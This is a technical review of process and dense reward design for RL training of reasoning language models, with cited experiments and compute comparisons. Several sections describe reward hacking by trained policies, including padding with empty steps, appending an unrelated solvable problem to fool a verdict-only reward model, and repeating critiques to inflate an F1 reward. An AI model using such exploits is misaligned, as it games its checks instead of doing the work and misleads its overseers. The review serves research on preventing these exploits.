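Summing step scores favors long solutions even when they contain an error. The mean doesn't grow with length alone, but a policy can reduce an error's effect on it by splitting the rest of its work into smaller steps. If sound steps score 0.9 and an error scores 0.2, one error among five steps gives a mean of 0.76, and one among twenty gives 0.865. The minimum stays at 0.2 however many sound steps the solution contains.

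Using the minimum step score as the reward favors short solutions. If the PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, a correct five-step solution avoids a low score 77% of the time, but a correct twenty-step solution does so only 36% of the time. Finding and correcting an earlier mistake also does not raise the reward, because the mistake still sets the minimum.

By default, *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a method for training on step rewards, gives a score of zero to every step after one the scorer marks wrong. Padding after an error then earns nothing, but padding before the error still earns reward if training adds up the step scores.

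If each step's reward is the change in the estimated chance of success, the rewards telescope, meaning they sum to the last estimate minus the first. Padding that leaves the estimate unchanged therefore earns no reward. But the policy can still gain by raising the last estimate, perhaps with a confident but wrong conclusion, unless the potential (here, the estimate) is set to zero at the end, as the shaping theorem requires.

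Step rewards can also be defined so that they add up to the lowest step score. The first step's reward is its own score, and each later step's reward is the change in the lowest score so far. For scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the rewards are 0.9, 0, −0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.2.

### Padding under summed scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems, adding a PRM's step scores to a reward for the correct answer. The policy's responses grew longer and filled with short steps that didn't help solve the problem, and eventually with steps of a single word or emoji. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%, whereas training on the correctness reward alone raised it to 30.6%.

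In one response, the step "Understand pattern" scored 0.98 and "Solve" scored 0.93, although neither contained any mathematics. Near the end, "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The response's total reward was 146.42, while the reward for a correct answer was only 5 in the paper's training runs.

Most of these scores are defensible. The PRM's training labels, like those of *Math-Shepherd*, recorded whether a model could still reach the right answer after a step. "Understand pattern" doesn't lower that chance, and the PRM rated "Step nothing" as poor. But when the step scores are summed, even a poor step increases the total reward if its score is above zero.

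Normalizing the scores only delayed the decline in accuracy. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after the second pass through the data to 12.4% after the fifth. In tests on artificially padded solutions, dividing the total by the number of steps or subtracting a penalty for each step could still favor repetition.

Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $s_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

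$$r_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\,0)$$

With $\eta=0.8$, a sound step scored 0.9 gets a reward of 0, an error scored 0.2 gets −0.6, and "Step nothing" gets −0.67. No step can get a positive reward, so padding the response with extra steps can't raise the total.

The second repair, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. In a solution of $K$ steps, the last step gets no process reward and the one before it keeps its whole score:

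$$r_k=\begin{cases}s_k-s_{k+1}&k<K-1\\ s_k&k=K-1\\ 0&k=K\end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to $s_1$, so steps after the first don't change the total. But each reward depends on the next step, which the policy hasn't written yet, and PPO learns from the reward-to-go. Gao and colleagues show that the reward-to-go at any step before the last is that step's own score plus the reward for correctness. Suppose a policy can already give a correct answer, which earns a reward of 5. The reward-to-go is 5 if it answers at once, but if it first writes a needless step that scores 0.9, the reward-to-go at that step is 5.9. Delta alone therefore still favors the needless step. Applying Clip first removes this bonus, because no step's score can then be above zero.

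The table shows accuracy on MATH after five passes through the data. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, while sampling draws tokens at random according to the policy's probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Delta alone didn't cause a collapse in these runs, so the extra bonus may be too small to matter over five passes. The repairs removed most of the harm. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, adding the combined version to the correctness reward improved MATH accuracy by an average of 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampling.

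### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum for most of the exploitation of PRMs. Best-of-N selection often ranks a solution by its lowest step score, and their method, PURE, trains the policy on the same quantity. If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to and including $w$ gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

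$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step.

The next table shows one of the paper's training examples, with $T=1$ and no baseline. The first three steps are only thoughts about the problem, and the other six are attempts to solve it. Steps 5, 7, 8 and 9 are wrong.

| Step | PRM score | Return, summed | Return, PURE |
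|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed scores, training makes the three thinking steps more likely and the attempted solution less likely. The policy can then learn to think about problems without solving them. Cheng and colleagues report this kind of exploitation and two others, responses with only one step and responses with none. PURE makes every step of the wrong solution less likely, especially the first wrong step.

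The researchers trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. Training with summed scores collapsed almost at once. Policies trained with PURE did about as well as those trained on checked answers, in about 30% of the training steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems reduced exploitation further and produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

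PURE's exact version can still favor a worse step, because each reward depends on the whole response. Suppose the first step scores 0.5 and the policy can follow it with a step that scores 0.9 or one that scores 0.4. The better step gets a return of zero because the first step still has the lowest score, while the worse step becomes the lowest and gets 0.4. This problem arises only when the lowest score is positive. Rewarding each step by the change in the lowest score so far would avoid it, since the better step would get 0 and the worse one −0.1.

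### Too many steps, or only one

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a PRM as the reward. The PRM explains its judgement of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It doesn't see the correct answer.

In one version, 60% of the reward came from the verdict and 40% from the share of steps marked correct. The policy learned to divide its work into ever smaller steps. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80, but took 39 steps at training step 270, including one that contained only the observation that "$97_b$ is another number in base b".

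The shorter and longer solutions both reached the right answer. If the process reward model (PRM) marked every step correct, the longer one earned no extra reward. Extra steps raise the reward when a solution contains a mistake. If the PRM rejects the solution but marks only one step wrong, a five-step solution earns 0.32 and a twenty-step solution earns 0.38.

Another version produced the opposite behavior. Each step earned +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into one step. This probably had more to do with the baseline than with dividing the reward. Training subtracted the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.1, a correct ten-step solution totals 0 and a correct one-step solution totals 0.9. Cheng and colleagues changed their baseline to prevent a collapse to one step. Rahman and colleagues instead point to the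 division, because one correct step earns 1 and several have to share that amount. But ten rewards of 0.1 also add up to 1, so without the baseline, the reward-to-go at the start of the solution is the same.

### Whole-response scores are exploitable too

Rahman and colleagues found the most damaging exploitation when the PRM's verdict on the whole response was the only reward. The policy attempted the problem it was given, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, it received a reward of 1 after giving the wrong answer to a question about walking speed and then correctly multiplying a small matrix by −1/2.

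With the two reward models that judge each step before giving a verdict, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With the reward model that gives only a verdict, the reward rose smoothly until about training step 400, and then training collapsed. Accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero in all three cases. Requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it fixed the problem.

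Another experiment rewarded the policy for agreeing with the most common answer among 16 responses. This reward stopped working after 150 training steps, when the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Even a program that checks answers can fail. Cheng and colleagues describe long, highly repetitive responses that their checker accepted as correct. Training on these responses caused a sudden collapse within five updates.

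Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, saw repetition in a different kind of task. Their policy is a reward model that critiques two responses and then chooses the better one. A process reward compares its critiques with a person's. At first, this reward used recall, the share of the person's points that the policy also made, and the policy produced far too many critiques.

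They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the policy's points that match the person's. Late in a long run, the policy began repeating the same critiques. Its outputs became extremely long and its process reward rose, but it chose the better response less often.

Repetition can raise the F1 score. Suppose the person made two points, and the policy makes one matching point and two wrong ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, below the 0.5 needed for the reward. If the policy writes the matching point four times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

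This process reward and the step-share reward in *ScalePRM* each gave the whole response one number, so the padding and repetition arose without separate rewards for individual tokens.

### Three causes

A bad rule for combining scores can reward exploitation even if the scorer is perfect. The clearest example is padding a response when its scores are summed or averaged. Cheng and colleagues tested this most directly by changing the rule while keeping the process reward model (PRM) the same. But adding checked answers further improved their method, PURE, which suggests that flaws in the PRM's scores also contributed.

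An inaccurate scorer gives high scores to bad work, and no way of combining the scores can fully correct that. The appended matrix problem is an example. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that noisier step scores may lead to severe exploitation. They suggest the noise may come from too few step-level annotations.

The two causes can reinforce each other. Rahman and colleagues tried applying GRPO's update only to correct steps in well-rated solutions and incorrect steps in poorly rated ones. Without a penalty on extra steps, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM found few of the errors in long solutions, so padding also made the PRM less accurate.

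The third cause is stronger optimization of a flawed score, because better credit assignment can lead the policy more quickly to responses that the scorer overrates. Improving the combining rule wouldn't help, but improving the scorer or stopping training earlier might.

### Paying for the process only when the outcome is right

One defence is to give process rewards only to responses with a correct outcome. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, use this rule for programming, in a method first released as Posterior-GRPO. A reward model rates the written reasoning from 0 to 1, and the total reward is

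$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{out}}+\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}}=1]\,R_{\text{proc}}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A wrong program gets no reward for well-written reasoning. When all the programs in a group are correct, GRPO alone would get no signal, but the process reward can still distinguish between them.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score on the paper's programming benchmarks rose from 50.4% to 54.9% with outcome rewards and to 58.5% with gated process rewards. The reward model that produced the process scores preferred the better reasoning trace in only 62.6% of 219 pairs that the researchers had checked by hand, where guessing would get 50%.

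Fan and colleagues describe correctness as a hard constraint, but a policy can still earn more reward while solving fewer problems. Leaving out the format reward, a policy that solves 60% of problems, with an average process score of 0.4 on its correct solutions, earns an average of 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. If it solved only 50% but raised the process score to 0.9, it would earn 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95. Without the gate, incorrect solutions would also earn process scores. If their averages matched those of the correct solutions, the same change would raise the average reward from 1.0 to 1.4, so the gate does reduce the incentive. A smaller weight on the process score would reduce it further.

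The gate also withholds credit for partial progress when every response to a hard problem is wrong, which is when process rewards might help most. Fan and colleagues note that code based on good reasoning can fail the tests because of a missing import, while code based on flawed reasoning sometimes passes by chance.

Passing by chance is a bigger problem when the outcome is easy to guess. Wang and colleagues' policy chooses between only two responses, and they found that roughly a quarter to almost half of correct choices, depending on the model, came with flawed critiques. Such mismatches were rare on mathematics problems.

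Their own method uses the same gate, and they report an average accuracy of 64.8% with it and 62.8% without. But their seven benchmark scores for the gated version average 63.4%, which reduces the gain to about 0.6 points. The ungated version did slightly better on two of the seven benchmarks, but its critiques stopped improving or got worse later in training, so the gate may matter more in long runs.

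### Keeping the scorer up to date

Wang and colleagues train a second model to predict the process reward where no human critique is available. Like PRIME's reward model, it has to be updated as the policy changes. Its accuracy gradually fell during training when they froze it, but it stayed accurate when they updated it at every step using the policy's latest critiques.

Updating a scorer requires new labels that the policy can't easily exploit. PRIME gets them from checked answers, and Wang and colleagues get them by comparing the policy's critiques with human ones. If that comparison counts a repeated critique as several good ones, the updated scorer will learn to reward repetition too. Measuring the scorer's accuracy against the same kind of comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake.

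### Does density itself make exploitation worse?

A fair test would train one policy on a reward model's single final score and another on the same score divided among the tokens. A judge not used in training would then compare the two policies.

The preference experiments in *RED* give mixed evidence that better credit assignment mainly helps a policy exploit the reward model. On general questions with LLaMA 3 8B, dense credit clearly raised the average reward but barely changed the policy's margin over its starting point, as judged by GPT-4. This is consistent with exploitation, but LLaMA-7B improved greatly on both measures, and Qwen2.5's margin rose on summaries. GPT-4 may also miss real improvements.

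The closest comparison for mathematics is in *ScalePRM*. Using only the process reward model's final verdict gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition. Using the same verdict but updating only the steps whose marks agreed with it gave 44.0%. Reliably solving one more AIME problem would raise the average by 1.1 points, so the 2.9-point difference is equivalent to fewer than three AIME problems. The second method also changes how much of each response the policy learns from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density.

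Final scores alone can't show whether dense training makes the policy exploit the reward model more or just optimize its score faster. To tell the difference, researchers would have to track the independent judge's rating against the reward model's score throughout both runs. If the densely trained policy had a lower rating at the same reward, dense credit would be steering it toward the reward model's mistakes. If the ratings matched, dense training would only be reaching the same policies sooner, and stopping earlier would avoid the extra harm.

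## Do dense rewards speed learning once their cost is counted?

Needing fewer updates saves less time if each update takes longer. PRIME matched its baseline's final training reward in 40% of the updates, but each update took longer, so it needed about half the baseline's time.

Suppose a method cuts each response at five evenly spaced points and samples four endings from each. The endings average half the length of a response, so the 20 endings use as many tokens as ten more responses, and an update uses 11 times as many tokens as an ordinary GRPO update. The update takes less than 11 times as long, because the model generates the endings in large batches and never trains on them. Comparing methods at equal updates therefore ignores the extra sampling, comparing at equal tokens counts all of it, and comparing at equal training time counts part of it.

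Human labels are a separate cost. Developers pay for them before training and can reuse them in later runs, but they must sample new endings for every update.

### Counting labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared methods that need very different amounts of labeling. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found a mistake in the reasoning. For example, one model correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks every two days, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

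For process feedback, the researchers fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions, which contain hundreds of tokens per question. Outcome feedback required only the final answer, which is one to four tokens long. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer, a method called expert iteration. Other versions trained on the solutions an outcome reward model (ORM) scored highest, or chose each step with a process reward model (PRM) trained on human step labels. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

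| Training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Correct answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

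Training on correct answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on written solutions, with far less labeling, but the reasoning behind those answers was wrong more often. Training on ORM scores removed most of that difference without step labels. The ORM learned only from final answers, yet its predictions after each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final outcome 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer. The ORM version was also more selective, training only on the highest-scoring of the 96 solutions, while the version without an ORM trained on every correct one.

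The last two rows come closest to comparing step labels with outcome labels, and they show no clear difference. The trace error rates are rough estimates because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 3.4% rate would be 0% if a solution counted as wrong only when both raters found a mistake, and 6.8% if one rater was enough. Expert iteration also trains the model to imitate selected solutions instead of following a policy gradient, so these results don't show how quickly PPO or GRPO would learn from either kind of feedback.

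### Counting tokens and training time

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured updates, generated tokens and GPU time on the same runs. They did 1,668 runs on six models of up to 4 billion parameters. They wrote down each study's hypotheses and main comparisons before running it, though in internal files rather than a public registry. Within a study, the methods used the same prompts and evaluation samples for each random seed, which makes small differences easier to detect. Accuracy is the share of correct responses over eight attempts at each of 200 held-out MATH problems.

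Their Monte Carlo reward works much like the example above. It cuts each response at five fixed positions, samples endings from each, and adds the change in success rate over each segment to GRPO's usual advantage. With four endings per position, the endings made up 91% of all generated tokens, as the arithmetic in the example predicts.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training with the Monte Carlo reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates with GRPO and only 50 with the Monte Carlo reward. When both used the same number of tokens, the Monte Carlo reward ended 14.3 points behind in the original study of five seeds. The table shows results from a further study of twelve seeds, given as the Monte Carlo reward's accuracy minus GRPO's in percentage points.

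| Endings per position | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The deficits at equal time are smaller because GRPO trains on a much larger share of its tokens, which slows it down. On an H200 GPU, GRPO took 0.43 hours to use the whole budget, while the four-ending reward took 0.14 hours. GRPO would make about 190 updates in 0.14 hours. Singh and colleagues planned the comparisons at equal tokens in advance but mark those at equal updates and equal time as exploratory.

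Sampling fewer endings helped because the extra ones added little. Random variation in the endings accounted for 4% of the mean squared size of the four-ending update. With the same number of tokens, the four-ending reward also trailed by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models, with three seeds each, and by 9.8 points on GSM8K.

### Giving dense rewards more time

Fifty updates may be too few for a dense reward to show its benefit. Another preregistered study therefore trained four variants for as long as GRPO took to use its whole token budget. It also raised the response length limit from 380 to 768 tokens.

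| Variant | Accuracy minus GRPO's (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four endings per position | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| One ending per position | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| VinePPO-style | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| Training on the endings too | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

The VinePPO-style variant uses changes in estimated value as the advantages and takes four optimizer steps on each batch. Both this variant and the one-ending variant came close to GRPO. The one-ending variant took about 25% more time to reach GRPO's final accuracy, though the data don't rule out a small gain for it. Training on the endings did worst because each update took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for GRPO. This method avoids wasting tokens but spends more time on the slowest part of training.

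VinePPO saved training time over PPO, not GRPO, but ProbePO beat GRPO at equal GPU time. ProbePO sampled at most 40 endings per group of eight responses, the same number as the one-ending variant. However, it chooses where to sample, while the one-ending variant samples at fixed positions, many of which may fall where the model's next words don't affect the score. Where a method samples may therefore matter as much as how many endings it samples, although the two papers used different models and settings.

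A learned critic avoids sampling altogether. Singh and colleagues fitted a simple linear model that predicts success from the policy's internal state, and refitted it at every update. Over 24 seeds at equal tokens, crediting each segment with the change in predicted success gave accuracy 0.4 points below GRPO's, which could easily be chance. Using the prediction only as a baseline for the final score gave accuracy 0.7 points above GRPO's, but only at the last evaluation. The critic lengthened training by almost a quarter, and at equal training time the two versions trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points. PPO's usual critic would need more compute, though its predictions might also be better.

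### Why a good gradient isn't enough

Before training with a dense reward, researchers can test with little compute whether its update points toward higher accuracy. Singh and colleagues first removed the part of the update that reweighting whole responses could produce. They then measured the cosine between the rest and an independent estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

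The Monte Carlo reward had a cosine of 0.84. Shuffling the same rewards within each response reduced the cosine to −0.01, so the result depends on which tokens get the credit. But the independent estimate also came from sampled endings, which favors a reward computed the same way.

An implicit reward in the style of PRIME also had a cosine of −0.01. This reward was the log-ratio of the policy's token probabilities to the reference policy's, which is the KL penalty with its sign reversed. PRIME instead trains a separate model on outcomes, and Singh and colleagues say they didn't test such a model at matched compute, so the result is weak evidence against PRIME.

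Even a high cosine didn't guarantee better training. In a separate study, the researchers compared methods after the same number of updates, at ten times the learning rate. GRPO improved accuracy by 5.6 points. Adding the Monte Carlo reward with a weight of 1 or less kept accuracy within 3 points of GRPO's, but a weight of 5 left accuracy 12.4 points lower. The compute used for sampling can't explain this failure, because the comparison didn't account for it.

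During the high-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while the cosine stayed between 0.97 and 1. Response length hardly changed, so the policy wasn't padding its responses. Its choices became more random, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimizing the dense reward. The cosine couldn't have been used to detect this, because it measures only direction, not how the update weights whole responses.

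They also measured gradient efficiency, which takes noise into account:

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\langle u,\hat h\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

Here $u$ is the update and $\hat h$ is the estimated gradient of accuracy. The numerator grows as the update points more consistently toward higher accuracy, and the denominator grows with noise. The four-ending reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update, but only 0.15 times as efficient per token. The per-token figure was 0.27 for two endings and 0.45 for one. The three rewards finished in the same order when compared at equal tokens.

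To make forecasts from efficiency, the researchers assumed that a model trained with a reward whose efficiency is 0.45 learns as much from a million tokens as a model trained with GRPO learns from 450,000. The table compares the forecasts with the results, in percent.

| Endings per position | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 31.9 | 29.9 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 34.3 |

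The forecasts are accurate enough to identify a method that is far behind, but their errors of one or two points are as large as the gains being compared. For the two versions of the learned critic, the same forecasting method predicted average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points over the course of training, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0. One likely reason is that efficiency describes a single step from the starting policy, while training takes hundreds of steps and changes the policy along the way.

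### Is there a better use for the compute?

Singh and colleagues also tried using a little extra compute to choose problems. They used the linear critic to pick problems that the policy was likely to solve about half the time, to avoid groups of responses that are all correct or all wrong. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems.

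Ordinary GRPO came within half a point of these results when it started with twice the learning rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate also had to decline during training. A dense reward that beats GRPO by a point or two may therefore be no better than GRPO with a well-tuned learning rate, which adds no computation per update.

### How far do these results apply?

The responses in this study were very short. With the 380-token limit, 73% of responses were cut off at the start of training, so every run was partly learning to finish within the limit. With a 768-token limit, 20% were cut off, and the four-ending reward's deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points instead of 14.3. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and the study didn't test whether the deficit would keep shrinking at that length.

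The matched-compute comparisons of dense rewards covered only Qwen models. In experiments that didn't match compute, Singh and colleagues tried dense rewards on Qwen2.5-7B in 43 runs, and no setting beat the average gain from outcome rewards. The only positive results came from Phi-4 trials with one seed each.

The study also tested adapted versions of published dense methods. Its VinePPO-style variant, for example, cuts responses at fixed positions that may fall in the middle of a reasoning step. All the problems had checkable answers, so the study doesn't show how dense rewards would perform when the score comes from a model of human preferences.

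### Gains from partial credit

Three other studies from 2026 report gains on language tasks from rewards they call dense. In each, the reward is a graded score given to the whole response after its last token. It can distinguish between two failed responses, but it doesn't identify which tokens were responsible for the score.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the AIME 2025 competition. Before training, the model solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this rate to 10.2%. A reward that also gave partial credit for five milestones in the solution, checked by a 32-billion-parameter model, raised it to 92.2%.

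In a simpler task, the policy had to produce a particular film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B did so 0.5% of the time before training, 10% after training with a reward for exact matches only, and 49% after training with a reward that gave partial credit for close matches. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation, either before training or after training with either reward.

Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the AIME model that they had first taught to avoid the right answer. It never solved the problem with either reward, but with partial credit its average reward rose to about 0.6. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But the reward scheme also gave 0.6 for the answer 118, a known near miss for the correct 117, so the model may have just learned to give that answer.

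A sparse reward can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation 3.5% of the time and made no progress for about 40 steps, but then reached 99.9% with a reward only for exact matches. The AIME result is a best case for partial credit, because the researchers trained and tested on the same problem and wrote the milestones for it. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to check the milestones. Richer feedback can help even when credit isn't divided more finely, as in SDPO, where a version with uniform credit still beat GRPO.

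In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain on a wider range of problems. They trained Qwen3-8B on MATH with GRPO and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the reasoning in pairs of responses, so that even a group of wrong answers could produce a training signal. Over three seeds, the model needed about 10% fewer updates to reach a given accuracy.

Each update used 64 groups of 16 responses, and the first stage of scoring alone takes 16 comparisons per group, or 1,024 per update. If the comparisons add more than about 10% to the compute for each update, they cancel the saving from needing fewer updates. Kwok and colleagues report sample efficiency in updates and don't count this extra compute.

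Partial credit takes much less work to assign when a program can compute it. In Xiao, Wang and colleagues' *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), a model has to put between two and eight missing paragraphs back into a long document in the right order. The reward is the share of paragraphs in the right place, so a model that places four of eight correctly gets 0.5. A random order of eight paragraphs is completely right once in 40,320 attempts, but it puts one paragraph in the right place on average.

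Rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as giving partial credit with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but much worse with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made training unstable. Computing either reward only requires comparing two short lists, so accounting for the compute used in scoring is unlikely to change this result.

### How reliable are the published comparisons?

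Zhang's survey audits 42 papers on credit assignment for items such as matched budgets, overhead and repeated training runs. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning reported repeated runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. But without repeated runs, readers can't tell a small gain from ordinary variation between seeds. For example, Singh and colleagues found a gain from choosing problems on Qwen3-1.7B over six seeds, but not over eighteen new ones.

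Zhang's survey covers papers up to July 2026 and finds none that systematically works out how to divide a fixed budget between more responses and more precise credit. Zhang expects precise credit to become worth the extra compute as responses get longer. That seems plausible for agents that take many actions, but it depends on how the extra compute grows. Sampling from five positions in each response adds the same proportion of tokens at any length, whereas sampling after every step adds a larger proportion as the number of steps increases.

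When the score comes from human preferences, sampled endings take more compute because the reward model has to score each one. Attention-based credit adds almost no compute, so a comparison at equal updates is already close to one at equal time. Evidence is still needed that it works better than spreading the score evenly over the tokens, and better than a terminal-reward baseline with a well-tuned $\lambda$ in GAE.
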